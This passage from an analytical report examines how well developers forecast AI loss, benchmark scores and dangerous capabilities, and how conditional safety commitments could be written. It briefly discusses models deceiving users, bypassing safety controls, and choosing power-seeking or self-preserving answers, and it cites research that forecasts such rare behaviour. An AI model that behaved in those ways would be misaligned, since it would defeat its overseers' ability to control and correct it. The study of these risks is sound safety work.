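The results also depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. One training dataset looked better than another on a reading test when they measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Ten tasks appeared in two separate projects, and three of them followed different patterns in each, even where both projects had trained models on the same data.

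Lourie, Hu and Cho arrived at the 39 per cent figure by re-examining finished runs and counting a task as predictable only if its scores fell close to a straight line after a simple transformation. The remaining 61 per cent is therefore not a failure rate for forecasts. A forecaster who expected an S-curve might have done well on some of the tasks with sudden jumps, and at least one task that seemed to have no trend had one when the models covered a wider range of losses. But the study does show that a developer can't assume a score will follow the curve just because the loss does.

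*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports a more optimistic result: its formula, given in the previous section, described scores well as long as the ratio of training tokens to weights stayed fixed. The two results are compatible because scores are much more predictable when a developer keeps its recipe constant and chooses tests that its pilots can already partly pass than they are across a broad collection of tasks and training set-ups.

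In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a ByteDance study, Xu, Chen and colleagues predicted how a model with 70 billion weights would score on eight tests covering mathematics, reasoning, programming, reading and general knowledge. Their largest pilot model had 12 billion weights and used about a twenty-seventh of the target model's compute.

They grouped questions by difficulty, extrapolated each group separately, dropped the groups with no usable trend, and then converted the result into a score for the whole test. The average error in their main comparison was 1.63 percentage points and the worst was 2.38. (The abstract gives a slightly lower average, 1.36.) Three simpler methods did worse on the same model:

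| Method | Average error (points) | Worst error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping by difficulty | 1.63 | 2.38 |
| Compute straight to score | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| Compute to success rate over repeated attempts | 5.02 | 8.80 |
| Compute to loss to score | 5.29 | 9.39 |

However, the winning method used the results of another finished model, either an in-house one or a public model with 72 billion weights, to convert the partial score into a full one. Without those results, the average error rose to 3.96 points and the worst to 8.80, no better than the simplest alternative. A developer whose next model will be far ahead of all existing models has no comparable model to use. Xu and colleagues also compared several versions of their method by how well each predicted the finished 70-billion-weight model, which probably makes the best version look more accurate than it would be on a new model.

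Forecasting is easier once a training run has begun. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of a run to predict scores at step 1.4 million. Its forecasts, based on how well the model anticipates expert solutions, were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points across ten tests. Forecasts based on loss were off by 5.9 points, and those based on compute by 5.5.

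The errors behind this average varied a lot between tests. The new measures were the most accurate on five of the ten tests, and their error ranged from 0.1 to 6.9 points. On the test where they missed by 6.9 points, the curve based on compute was almost exactly right. The loss-based curve was off by 13.1 points on one set of science questions but by only 0.1 on an easier set from the same source. These results come from a backtest on one model with 7 billion weights, and the ten tests did not include the hard reasoning or agent tasks that matter most for safety.

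*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict the rest of a model's learning curves from the early part. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, 44 per cent lower than that of the usual S-shaped curves, which implies an average error of about 3.6 points for those curves. It also correctly predicted 76.6 per cent of the time which of two training configurations would finish ahead.

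Developers often want forecasts to help them choose between options, and small models are quite good at this. The proxy measures correctly ranked more than 85 per cent of pairs drawn from 25 collections of training data, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the models they were predicting. But a developer can know which dataset will produce the better model without knowing whether that model will cross a safety threshold.

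### Forecasts whose dates have passed

Forecasts of the best score in the world at a given date are easier for outsiders to check. In early 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, by Pimpale and colleagues, predicted agents' scores in January 2026 on three tests. SWE-Bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real bugs in open-source software, Cybench consists of hacking challenges, and RE-Bench measures AI research engineering, where a score of 1 matches a human expert.

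The researchers first backtested six methods on 38 models. Predicting a general measure of ability from the release date, and then a test score from that measure, gave typical errors of 8 to 10 percentage points on leading models. Predicting the score directly from the release date gave a typical error of 12.5 points. Some of these backtests covered only about two months, while the real forecasts had to cover almost a year.

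| Test | Forecast, simple set-up | Forecast, best set-up | Reported by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | About 74% simple, 81% best |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | About 80% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | No clearly comparable score |

The best score on SWE-Bench Verified at the start of 2026 was 80.9 per cent, which Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast for the best set-up was therefore about six points too high. The same model scored 74 per cent with little more than a command line, which suggests that the forecast for a simple set-up was about 20 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate set-ups, but the actual gap was about seven.

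They also forecast that the best agents would reach 90 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified in March 2026, with a 95 per cent range from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic reported a score above 90 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Scores had stayed flat for months and then jumped, which is why the January forecast was too high but the forecast date was almost right.

The forecast for hacking was too low. By January, leading models solved about four-fifths of Cybench, compared with two-thirds in the more optimistic forecast. A score of 90 per cent was forecast for December 2026, with a range starting in April 2026, but by April Mythos Preview was solving all the challenges that Anthropic gave it. Of these three tests, Cybench comes closest to measuring a dangerous ability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* had warned that its forecasts might be too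 conservative because they did not account for models that spend longer computing their answers.

Experts and other forecasters have underestimated AI progress by large margins. In 2021, forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be 12.7 per cent by mid-2022, but it was 50.3 per cent. In the 2022 tournament described in the previous section, the median expert expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

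Practice seems to help. *AI forecasting two years in* reviewed a later round of the forecasts on MATH and other tests, for which its author had published his own reasoning in advance. He became somewhat more optimistic that experts can forecast well if they have a little training and an incentive to be accurate. Experienced forecasters can still be wrong, though. The estimate of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, mentioned in the previous section, comes from a post whose author acknowledges in the title having underestimated AI again.

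Broader predictions are harder to score. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* assessed *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The essay predicted that effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, half from more computing and half from better algorithms. The scorecard, citing another writer's audit, rated this as on track, although individual models were above or below the trend by a factor of up to three. It also accepted the prediction that models would outpace college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, largely because of test scores. Evidence of how offices use AI might have led to a different verdict.

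Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single scale, is a more precise measure. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, which it said was above the earlier trend. The previous high was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The five-point gain equals slightly more than four months of progress at the earlier rate.

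A trend line like this is useful for planning, but it is a forecast only if someone extends it to a date and gives a margin of error. Without that margin, nobody can say whether a score of 174 should have surprised a forecaster. The index also combines many skills into one number, so a company would still have to work out what 174 means for a particular danger.

### Dangerous capabilities

OpenAI has come closest to publishing advance warnings about its own models. In February 2025 it wrote that its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, the level its framework calls "High". In June it said it expected upcoming models to reach that level. A month later it released ChatGPT agent with the safeguards for "High".

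The second warning was about cybersecurity. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach "High" in that field. It reported that scores on hacking exercises had risen from 27 per cent for GPT-5 in August to 76 per cent for a newer model in November. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity.

Both warnings pointed in the right direction and gave outsiders some time to prepare, but they are weak evidence that anyone can forecast dangerous capabilities. Neither included a date or a probability, so neither would have been wrong if it had taken years to come true. OpenAI also decided for itself when a model had reached the level. In both cases it introduced the safeguards it had predicted, but it called them a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold,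 so whether the model had the dangerous ability remained unsettled.

The timing of OpenAI's most explicit warnings also limits their value. Each came one or two months before OpenAI released the first model treated as "High". OpenAI had probably already started training the model each time, so it may have based the warnings on early test results or checkpoints. Such warnings help a government prepare its defences, but they do not show that OpenAI could have made the same predictions before pretraining.

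Anthropic may have expected Claude Mythos Preview to be good at hacking, although this skill is sometimes cited as a surprise and Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks. A company that foresees a big improvement in coding will probably expect some improvement in hacking too.

To prepare the right safeguards, Anthropic would have needed to know how large the improvement would be and when it would arrive. It does not seem to have published an estimate of either before it trained the model, so the case can't be counted as a successful or failed forecast. Its account of the run describes signs of unusual ability appearing during training.

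One of the few expert forecasts that could be checked comes from biology. Around the beginning of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology and security experts when an AI model would match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most expected it to happen after 2030. Later testing indicated that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done it, so the experts were off by about five years.

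That test measures danger only indirectly, since answering questions about a laboratory problem is easier than solving it in practice. But a company that had scheduled its safeguards by the experts' forecast would have had them in place five years after even this early sign appeared.

Forecasts of propensity, or how a model will tend to behave, are even rarer. No developer seems to have published a numerical estimate, before pretraining a model, of how often it would deceive its users or bypass its safety controls. There also seems to be no public case of a developer giving the probability that a planned model would have a specific dangerous ability and later reporting whether it did.

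In 2023, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. More than three years later, the clearest public example is Marin, which forecasts loss and ordinary test scores for models far behind the frontier. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have to estimate when they will reach higher levels of risk, so regulators may be building up a private record of forecasts that outsiders cannot check for accuracy.

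Even if developers began publishing such forecasts now, it would take a long time to learn how accurate they were. Suppose a company gives a 13 per cent chance that its model will be able to break into well-defended networks, as the invented company did. If the model turns out to have that ability, the company may have been careless or merely unlucky. It would take about 50 such forecasts to reliably distinguish a forecaster whose 13 per cent predictions come true 13 per cent of the time from one whose predictions come true twice as often. A company that trains two or three major models a year would need many years to make that many forecasts about one ability, but it could get there sooner by forecasting several abilities for each model and pooling its results with other companies'.

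| What developers or experts forecast | Typical error | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | About 0.2 to 0.7 per cent at 100 to 300 times the compute of the pilots; much more with a poorly chosen formula | Good: several forecasts fixed before the result, at least one of them published in advance, but few at the frontier |
| Test scores | About 2 to 6 percentage points on average when extrapolating from smaller models or earlier checkpoints; about 38 in the worst expert forecast | Moderate: mostly backtests, on tests where smaller models already show some ability |
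| Dangerous capabilities and propensities | Unknown; one expert forecast of a biological proxy was about five years late | Very weak: a few warnings without probabilities, and almost nothing that anyone can score |

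## Why do forecasts miss?

Developers can predict a large model's loss well, so most bad forecasts go wrong in inferring from the loss what the finished model can or will do. Sometimes the test was a poor measure of what the forecaster wanted to predict. In other cases the measurements were good, but the developer or the whole field later changed something the forecaster had assumed would stay the same.

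### Sudden jumps

On some tasks, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain scale, after which their scores rise quickly to well above chance. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called such abilities "emergent" and included multi-step reasoning among their examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats their definition. If dangerous abilities appear this way, tests of small models will not reveal them in advance.

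Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of the jumps come from the scoring. They argued that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). A test that accepts only exact answers gives a near miss the same zero as nonsense, so it hides steady progress until the model starts getting whole answers right.

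If the steps in the hypothetical 20-step break-in are independent and equally hard, a model with an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at each step completes the break-in about 1 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step it finishes 12 per cent of the time, at 95 per cent it finishes 36 per cent of the time, and at 98 per cent it finishes 67 per cent of the time.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found this pattern in real models. It tested nineteen models on multi-step reasoning, and their scores stayed near zero until about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, then rose sharply. The researchers fitted a line to accuracy at each step for all but the top five models. The line correctly predicted the stronger models' accuracy at every intermediate step, but not at the last one. In one set of questions the last step was a simple division, so the most likely explanation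 is that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

A developer can therefore get earlier warning by scoring each step separately. But the jump in success on the whole task still matters, because an attacker needs the whole break-in to work. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make the same point about policy in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, since the outcome that matters there is often all-or-nothing.

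Smoother scoring also does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored two multiple-choice exams using the probability that a model gave to the right answer. Performance still improved sharply only once the loss fell below a certain level. This partly helps forecasters, since loss is predictable, but nobody knows where that level is until some model has passed it.

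Chance can matter too. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers of a training run. Their results on a test of longer sums fell into two clusters, even with a continuous score. The average over many runs could improve gradually while any single run either acquired the skill or did not. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed for some real jumps. That paper also reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point in training. Much of this evidence comes from small models, and it doesn't establish how often large ones jump.

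Snell and colleagues tried to predict the jumps. They finetuned weak models, which means training them further on examples of one task, and found that this made the ability appear in models that otherwise scored at chance. More examples made it appear in weaker models still. They described the score with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

score = b + a·max(L* − L, 0)

The forecast assumes that a model's score on a task stays at a baseline until its pretraining loss falls to L*, the loss at which the ability appears, and then rises. The researchers measured how L* changed with the number of finetuning examples, n, and fitted L* = k·(ln n)^α + c, where k, α and c are constants. They then extrapolated down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate when a model would manage the task without finetuning.

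The researchers fitted the formula to checkpoints with 3 billion weights and checked it on models with 7 billion and 13 billion. They counted a forecast as a success if it came within 0.1 of the true L*. By that standard, the formula worked up to 4.3 times ahead in compute on a general-knowledge exam and 3.9 times ahead on school mathematics, but only about twice ahead on two other tests. On the invented company's loss curve, a gap of 0.1 just beyond the largest pilot corresponds to a tenfold increase in compute, although many of the forecasts were much closer than 0.1. Even a forecast that works four times ahead doesn't reach far enough for a company whose next model will use ten times as much compute as its last. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast reached a thousand times ahead, but only for problems that small models could already sometimes solve.

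### Scores near zero

A score of zero shows very little about a model's true success rate. A model that fails all 200 of the invented company's questions could have a true success rate of up to about 1.5 per cent. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts and one that succeeds once in a thousand would probably both score zero. Yet on the company's curves, starting from its largest pilot, getting from the lower rate to the higher would take about 100,000 times as much compute.

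ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments, shows how quickly scores can rise from near zero. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent on the standard one. A forecaster who had only the near-zero scores in March could have fitted a curve that predicted high scores by almost any date.

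More attempts can make some near-zero scores measurable. If a model succeeds once in a thousand tries, 3,000 tries give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Partial credit and finetuning also help. Snell and colleagues applied their method to a hard programming test on which Meta's Llama 2 models scored between 0.04 and 0.16 per cent. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion, but had no larger model to check the forecast against. They also warn that finetuning on one task may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. Thousands of attempts also take a lot of computation when each one is a long break-in rather than a short question.

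### Gains after pretraining

The set-up around the model caused the 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores, and pretraining was the same for both. Better tools, longer computation at answer time and reinforcement learning can all raise a score without a change in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning has also grown quickly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, cite a more than tenfold increase in the compute for this stage between two OpenAI models, o1 and o3. They set out to make its results as predictable as those of pretraining, with this formula:

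R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_half/C)^b)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is that share before reinforcement learning, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. R_max is the ceiling on R, C_half is the compute that produces half of the total gain, and b is the steepness of the curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) of a run on a model with 8 billion weights. The fitted curve closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

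The ceiling depends heavily on the training method. In one comparison, doing one calculation at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, while three repeats of the same method differed by only about 0.02. Some methods that looked better at first had lower ceilings. A forecast that is accurate for one method can therefore mislead a company that later adopts a better one. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the result is weak evidence about abilities that the developer did not train for.

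In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on other kinds of task. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of training and continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts held up well in mathematics, the main subject of the training, but were less reliable for coding and planning, which are closer to what an attacker needs.

Two formulas, one with a ceiling and one that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute, both fitted the early steps almost perfectly. Later, a model trained only on mathematics followed the rising curve more closely, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. As with the loss floor in pretraining, a good fit to the early data could not show which formula was right.

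A company might look for warning signs in the model before reinforcement learning begins. On one view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes that base models, which have only been pretrained, often match their reinforcement-trained versions when both get many attempts. If so, giving a base model a thousand tries might show roughly what later training will bring out.

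A base model's best-of-many score can still underestimate the finished model, so developers should treat it as a clue and not as an upper limit. Cheng and colleagues found that one base model solved 34 per cent of problems in a planning puzzle called BoxNet within 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning it solved 51 per cent, and its success rate on a single attempt rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent. On many mathematics tests, however, the trained model did better on single attempts but solved fewer problems within 1,024 attempts than the base model had.

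A forecast made before pretraining also has to predict how capable the base model will be, because that model doesn't exist yet. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss predicted the final performance well. If the same held for language and code, a developer could forecast the pretraining loss and use it to help predict performance after reinforcement learning. But chess is much narrower, with one kind of data and answers that a program can check.

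None of these formulas accounts for methods invented after the forecast is made. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times as fast. Three of its four measures showed the acceleration. A forecast extrapolated from earlier models would have missed both the jump and the faster trend.

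### Changes in the data

Two series of open models, OpenLLaMA V1 and V2, differed only in their training text. Snell and colleagues compared them at equal loss on a third collection of text and found that V2 gained two abilities earlier. A company that improved its data after running its pilots would therefore see such abilities appear earlier than it had forecast.

Pretraining data also affects what later training does. *Primitives and Paths* describes experiments with controlled data mixtures, in which reinforcement learning tended to strengthen behaviour that pretraining had already produced. With a different mixture, the same reinforcement learning strengthened different behaviour.

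Cheng and colleagues found that the combination of model and training data can have unpredictable effects. They trained a Qwen model from Alibaba and a Gemma model from Google on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training changed the results again. On one programming test, the number of problems Qwen solved within many attempts moved in the opposite direction from when it trained on mathematics alone.

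Developers can reduce forecast errors caused by changes in the training data by settling the data before they forecast and repeating a few pilot runs whenever they change it. They could also train pilot models with and without sensitive material, such as security manuals, to see how much it changes the forecast. These pilots won't help if the material's effect appears only in larger models. Settling the data early can also be hard, because developers often have good commercial reasons to improve it at the last minute.

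### A faster pace of research

Forecasts that name a date assume that progress will continue at a known rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that the rate has changed. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative view that AI's help with research caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

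The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Its models may also be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Outsiders cannot resolve this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

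A threshold expected in 12 months under the old trend would arrive in about 11 months at 1.1 times the old rate, a little over 6 months at 1.9 times, and 4 months at 2.9 times. A company that scheduled its security work by the old trend could be half a year late.

The acceleration surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. A change of pace is hard to confirm early because few leading models come out each year. METR suggested in its original work on time horizons that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. Data from later models confirmed the speed-up.

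AI progress is also hard to forecast because AI now affects the pace of AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers what it would take to double the pace of progress. If better algorithms had supplied half of the past growth in effective compute, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so their own work would have to speed up more than threefold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, guesses about tenfold and calls the figure very uncertain.

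If better models keep speeding up the research behind their successors, progress will outpace even the new trend. If good ideas become harder to find, or experiments run short of compute, progress could fall behind it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Forecasters can watch for these changes and update often, but they cannot tell from past scores alone which effect will be stronger. Forecasts based on compute are less affected as long as the developer has fixed its training recipe, because a given recipe produces the same result even if faster research leads to a better one sooner.

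### Behaviour instead of ability

All the methods so far predict what a model can do rather than what it will tend to do. Even a perfect forecast of hacking skill would not have shown how likely a model was to use that skill without permission.

Researchers have made some progress on a narrower problem, which is predicting rare behaviour in a model that already exists. A safety test may use a thousand requests, while a popular model receives billions a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each test request would produce a given bad output, even when no bad output had appeared. They then looked at how the riskiest request got riskier as the number of requests grew:

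−ln Q(n) = K·n^(−γ)

Q(n) is the probability that a request at the top 1-in-n level of risk produces the bad output. The researchers fitted the constants K and γ to the ten riskiest requests in the test. If the top request in 100 has a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing the output and the top request in 1,000 has a 1-in-1,000 chance, the formula predicts a chance of about 1 in 50 for the top request in 100,000.

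Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the risk from the worst of 90,000. Their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. Across a wider set of these forecasts, their method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. The researchers also predicted how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers, but only on multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does when working freely.

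Other methods make rare outputs easier to measure. With ordinary sampling, 500 samples have only about a 5 per cent chance of including a 1-in-10,000 output. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) could estimate probabilities of that size from 500 samples. They sampled from an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful outputs much more often, and weighted each sample by how likely the original model was to produce it.

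Finding realistic examples of a rare behaviour is still difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared methods for doing so, and no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling until the behaviour turns up, then training a copy of the model on those examples. For the rarest behaviours, the initial sampling may take too long. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that OpenAI's simulations of how people will use a model become less informative as events get rarer.

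All these methods need a trained model and a behaviour that someone has already defined. Jones and colleagues also assume that requests after release will resemble those in the test, though attackers adapt and customers find new uses. A developer could apply the methods to a checkpoint, but not to a model it has yet to train. It also can't safely use the figures from an older model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* estimated the chance that prompts would make 12 models consume extreme amounts of resources, and the results varied substantially by model and type of prompt.

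### What better statistics could fix

Statistics can recover information already present in a pilot, a checkpoint or a finished model. Better methods could therefore remove many of the jumps caused by all-or-nothing scoring, detect abilities hidden by a score of zero, and estimate how often an existing model will show a specified rare behavior. They could also improve forecasts of reinforcement learning when the developer has already chosen the method. Where acquiring a skill depends on the random seed, repeated small runs could estimate the probability that a model will acquire it, but they could not predict the result of the single large run.

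Analysing old results can't reveal which data mix a developer will choose, what training methods will be invented, or how much the next model will speed up research. Developers can reduce forecast errors caused by changes in the data by fixing the mix early. Researchers may yet find something in small models that predicts how large ones will behave, but they don't yet have an established measure to extrapolate. A developer can at least publish the data, training methods and test set-up that its forecast assumes, so that outsiders can tell when a change has made the forecast out of date.

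## How should a commitment be written when capabilities are unknown?

Forecasts of dangerous abilities are unreliable, so a commitment made before training has to work even when the forecast is wrong. A conditional commitment sets out how the developer will respond if an ability appears, without predicting whether it will. People who expect the ability next year can therefore agree on the same text as people who think it will never appear, since the sceptics expect to do little more than run the tests. Holden Karnofsky made this case in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute.

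### The parts of a conditional commitment

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The developer may release such a model only if even a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from the released version. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't meet these conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

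A complete commitment has seven parts: a trigger, a way to measure it, a safety margin, an action, a deadline, a decision-maker, and rules for amendment. Karnofsky is most exact about the trigger. He counts a model as having the dangerous ability if its advice gives a certain kind of person a "substantial chance" of success, for instance more than 10 per cent. That person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Without such figures, two honest testers could disagree about whether the same model has the ability.

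Measurement is harder, because a direct experiment would mean asking people to build and release a weapon. Karnofsky suggests several substitutes. Volunteers could attempt the hardest steps in a laboratory with a harmless pathogen. A human expert could stand in for a future model, which would show where novices most need help and supply material for quicker tests. The simplest option to run is a proxy, a set of questions much easier than the real task. Because a model that passes may still lack the ability, a commitment that relies on such tests should name the more demanding test that follows a pass.

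The example sets a standard for the safeguards and leaves the method to the developer, who can adopt better methods as they appear. However, someone has to attack the safeguards to find out whether they meet the standard. The example has no deadline, but under METR's template for less advanced developers, a company that can't confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting its assessment must halt frontier development until it can.

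Karnofsky would also let early voluntary commitments include an escape clause for when a less careful competitor is close to building a more capable model. METR's suggested wording, which he quotes, makes the clause hard to use, because the company would first have to exhaust other ways of reducing the risk and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its development was no longer safe.

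Conditional commitments suit dangers that people can describe beforehand and prevent. Karnofsky thinks they are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, where it may be better to watch for problems and react.

### Rewriting a vague promise

In the 2024 version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a warning level before its safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". The company could have kept this promise by running another round of tests.

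A hypothetical company could replace the promise with a testable clause about hacking. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives a measurable danger level, which a model reaches when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. The clause below combines that level with the four-week deadline from METR's template. The other numbers are invented.

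| Part | The 2024 promise | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model reaches a warning level | The model solves half of a set of two-hour challenges, or a forecast filed before the run gives at least a 10 per cent chance that it will solve half of the eight-hour ones |
| Measurement | Early-warning tests | 40 unpublished challenges with ten attempts at each, at every doubling of effective compute; a retest cannot cancel a result |
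| Margin | An "adequate" buffer | The company acts at two hours because it believes the danger begins at eight |
| Action | Pause, or add protocols | Only the test team may use the model, and the company secures the weights against most malicious attackers |
| Deadline | None | 24 hours to restrict use; training stops if nobody has confirmed the security within four weeks. If the forecast is the trigger, the security must be ready before training starts |
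| Who decides | The company | An outside auditor |
| Amendment | The company may revise its framework | The company publishes changes two weeks ahead, and a weaker version does not apply to a run already under way |

Going from two hours to eight takes two doublings. If hacking ability doubled every 131 days, the rate METR found for leading models' general time horizon since 2023, the margin would give the company almost nine months. At twice that pace, it would have a little over four months, still much longer than the four-week deadline.

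The amendment rule is stricter than the ones in use. Under METR's template, a committee approves changes two weeks before they take effect, but the public sees them only when they take effect. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish them on the day they take effect. Neither rule would prevent a company from weakening a standard shortly before having to meet it, as Anthropic did eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4.

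People can still disagree about a commitment with exact numbers if it is unclear how the numbers relate to the promise. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, examined an early warning line for autonomous models. A model reached the line if it succeeded at half of five tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours each, and one success in ten attempts was enough for a task. Readers disagreed about whether this was the policy's original threshold or an early warning set below it. One concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy but might have chosen a bad warning test.

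The result of such a small test also depends on luck. If reaching the line means succeeding at three of the five tasks, a model that succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts at every task would reach it about a third of the time, and one that succeeds in 10 per cent would reach it about three-quarters of the time. A company that could retest until it got the result it wanted would often get it, so the rewritten clause makes the first positive result final.

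### Observed ability, expected ability and inputs

A trigger can depend on what a model has done, what its developer expects it to do, or what goes into making it.

A model's observed abilities are the best evidence of danger, but they cannot be tested until the model exists. Companies also describe dangerous abilities loosely. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews the complaint that observers could reasonably disagree about phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", from OpenAI's 2023 framework. Pistillo proposes triggers based on precursory capabilities, the component skills a model would need before it became dangerous. Standards bodies would agree on a common list, so that outsiders could compare companies' triggers. These triggers would be met earlier than ones based on the dangerous abilities themselves, provided that models gain the component skills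 first.

Inputs such as training compute are known before the run, and outsiders can check them, but the connection between compute and danger keeps changing. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that new laws assumed larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to other methods. It also cited growing evidence that progress from pretraining might be stalling, but that evidence has since been superseded. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) used figures from OpenAI and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

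The warning about laws has held up better. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so a trigger based only on pretraining would have treated the two models the same.

A commitment could use pretraining loss as a trigger. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Loss suits a commitment made before training because developers can forecast it well and then measure it exactly. It also reflects better algorithms, which a compute limit does not account for. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure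 of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred loss to compute because much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from more efficient use of compute.

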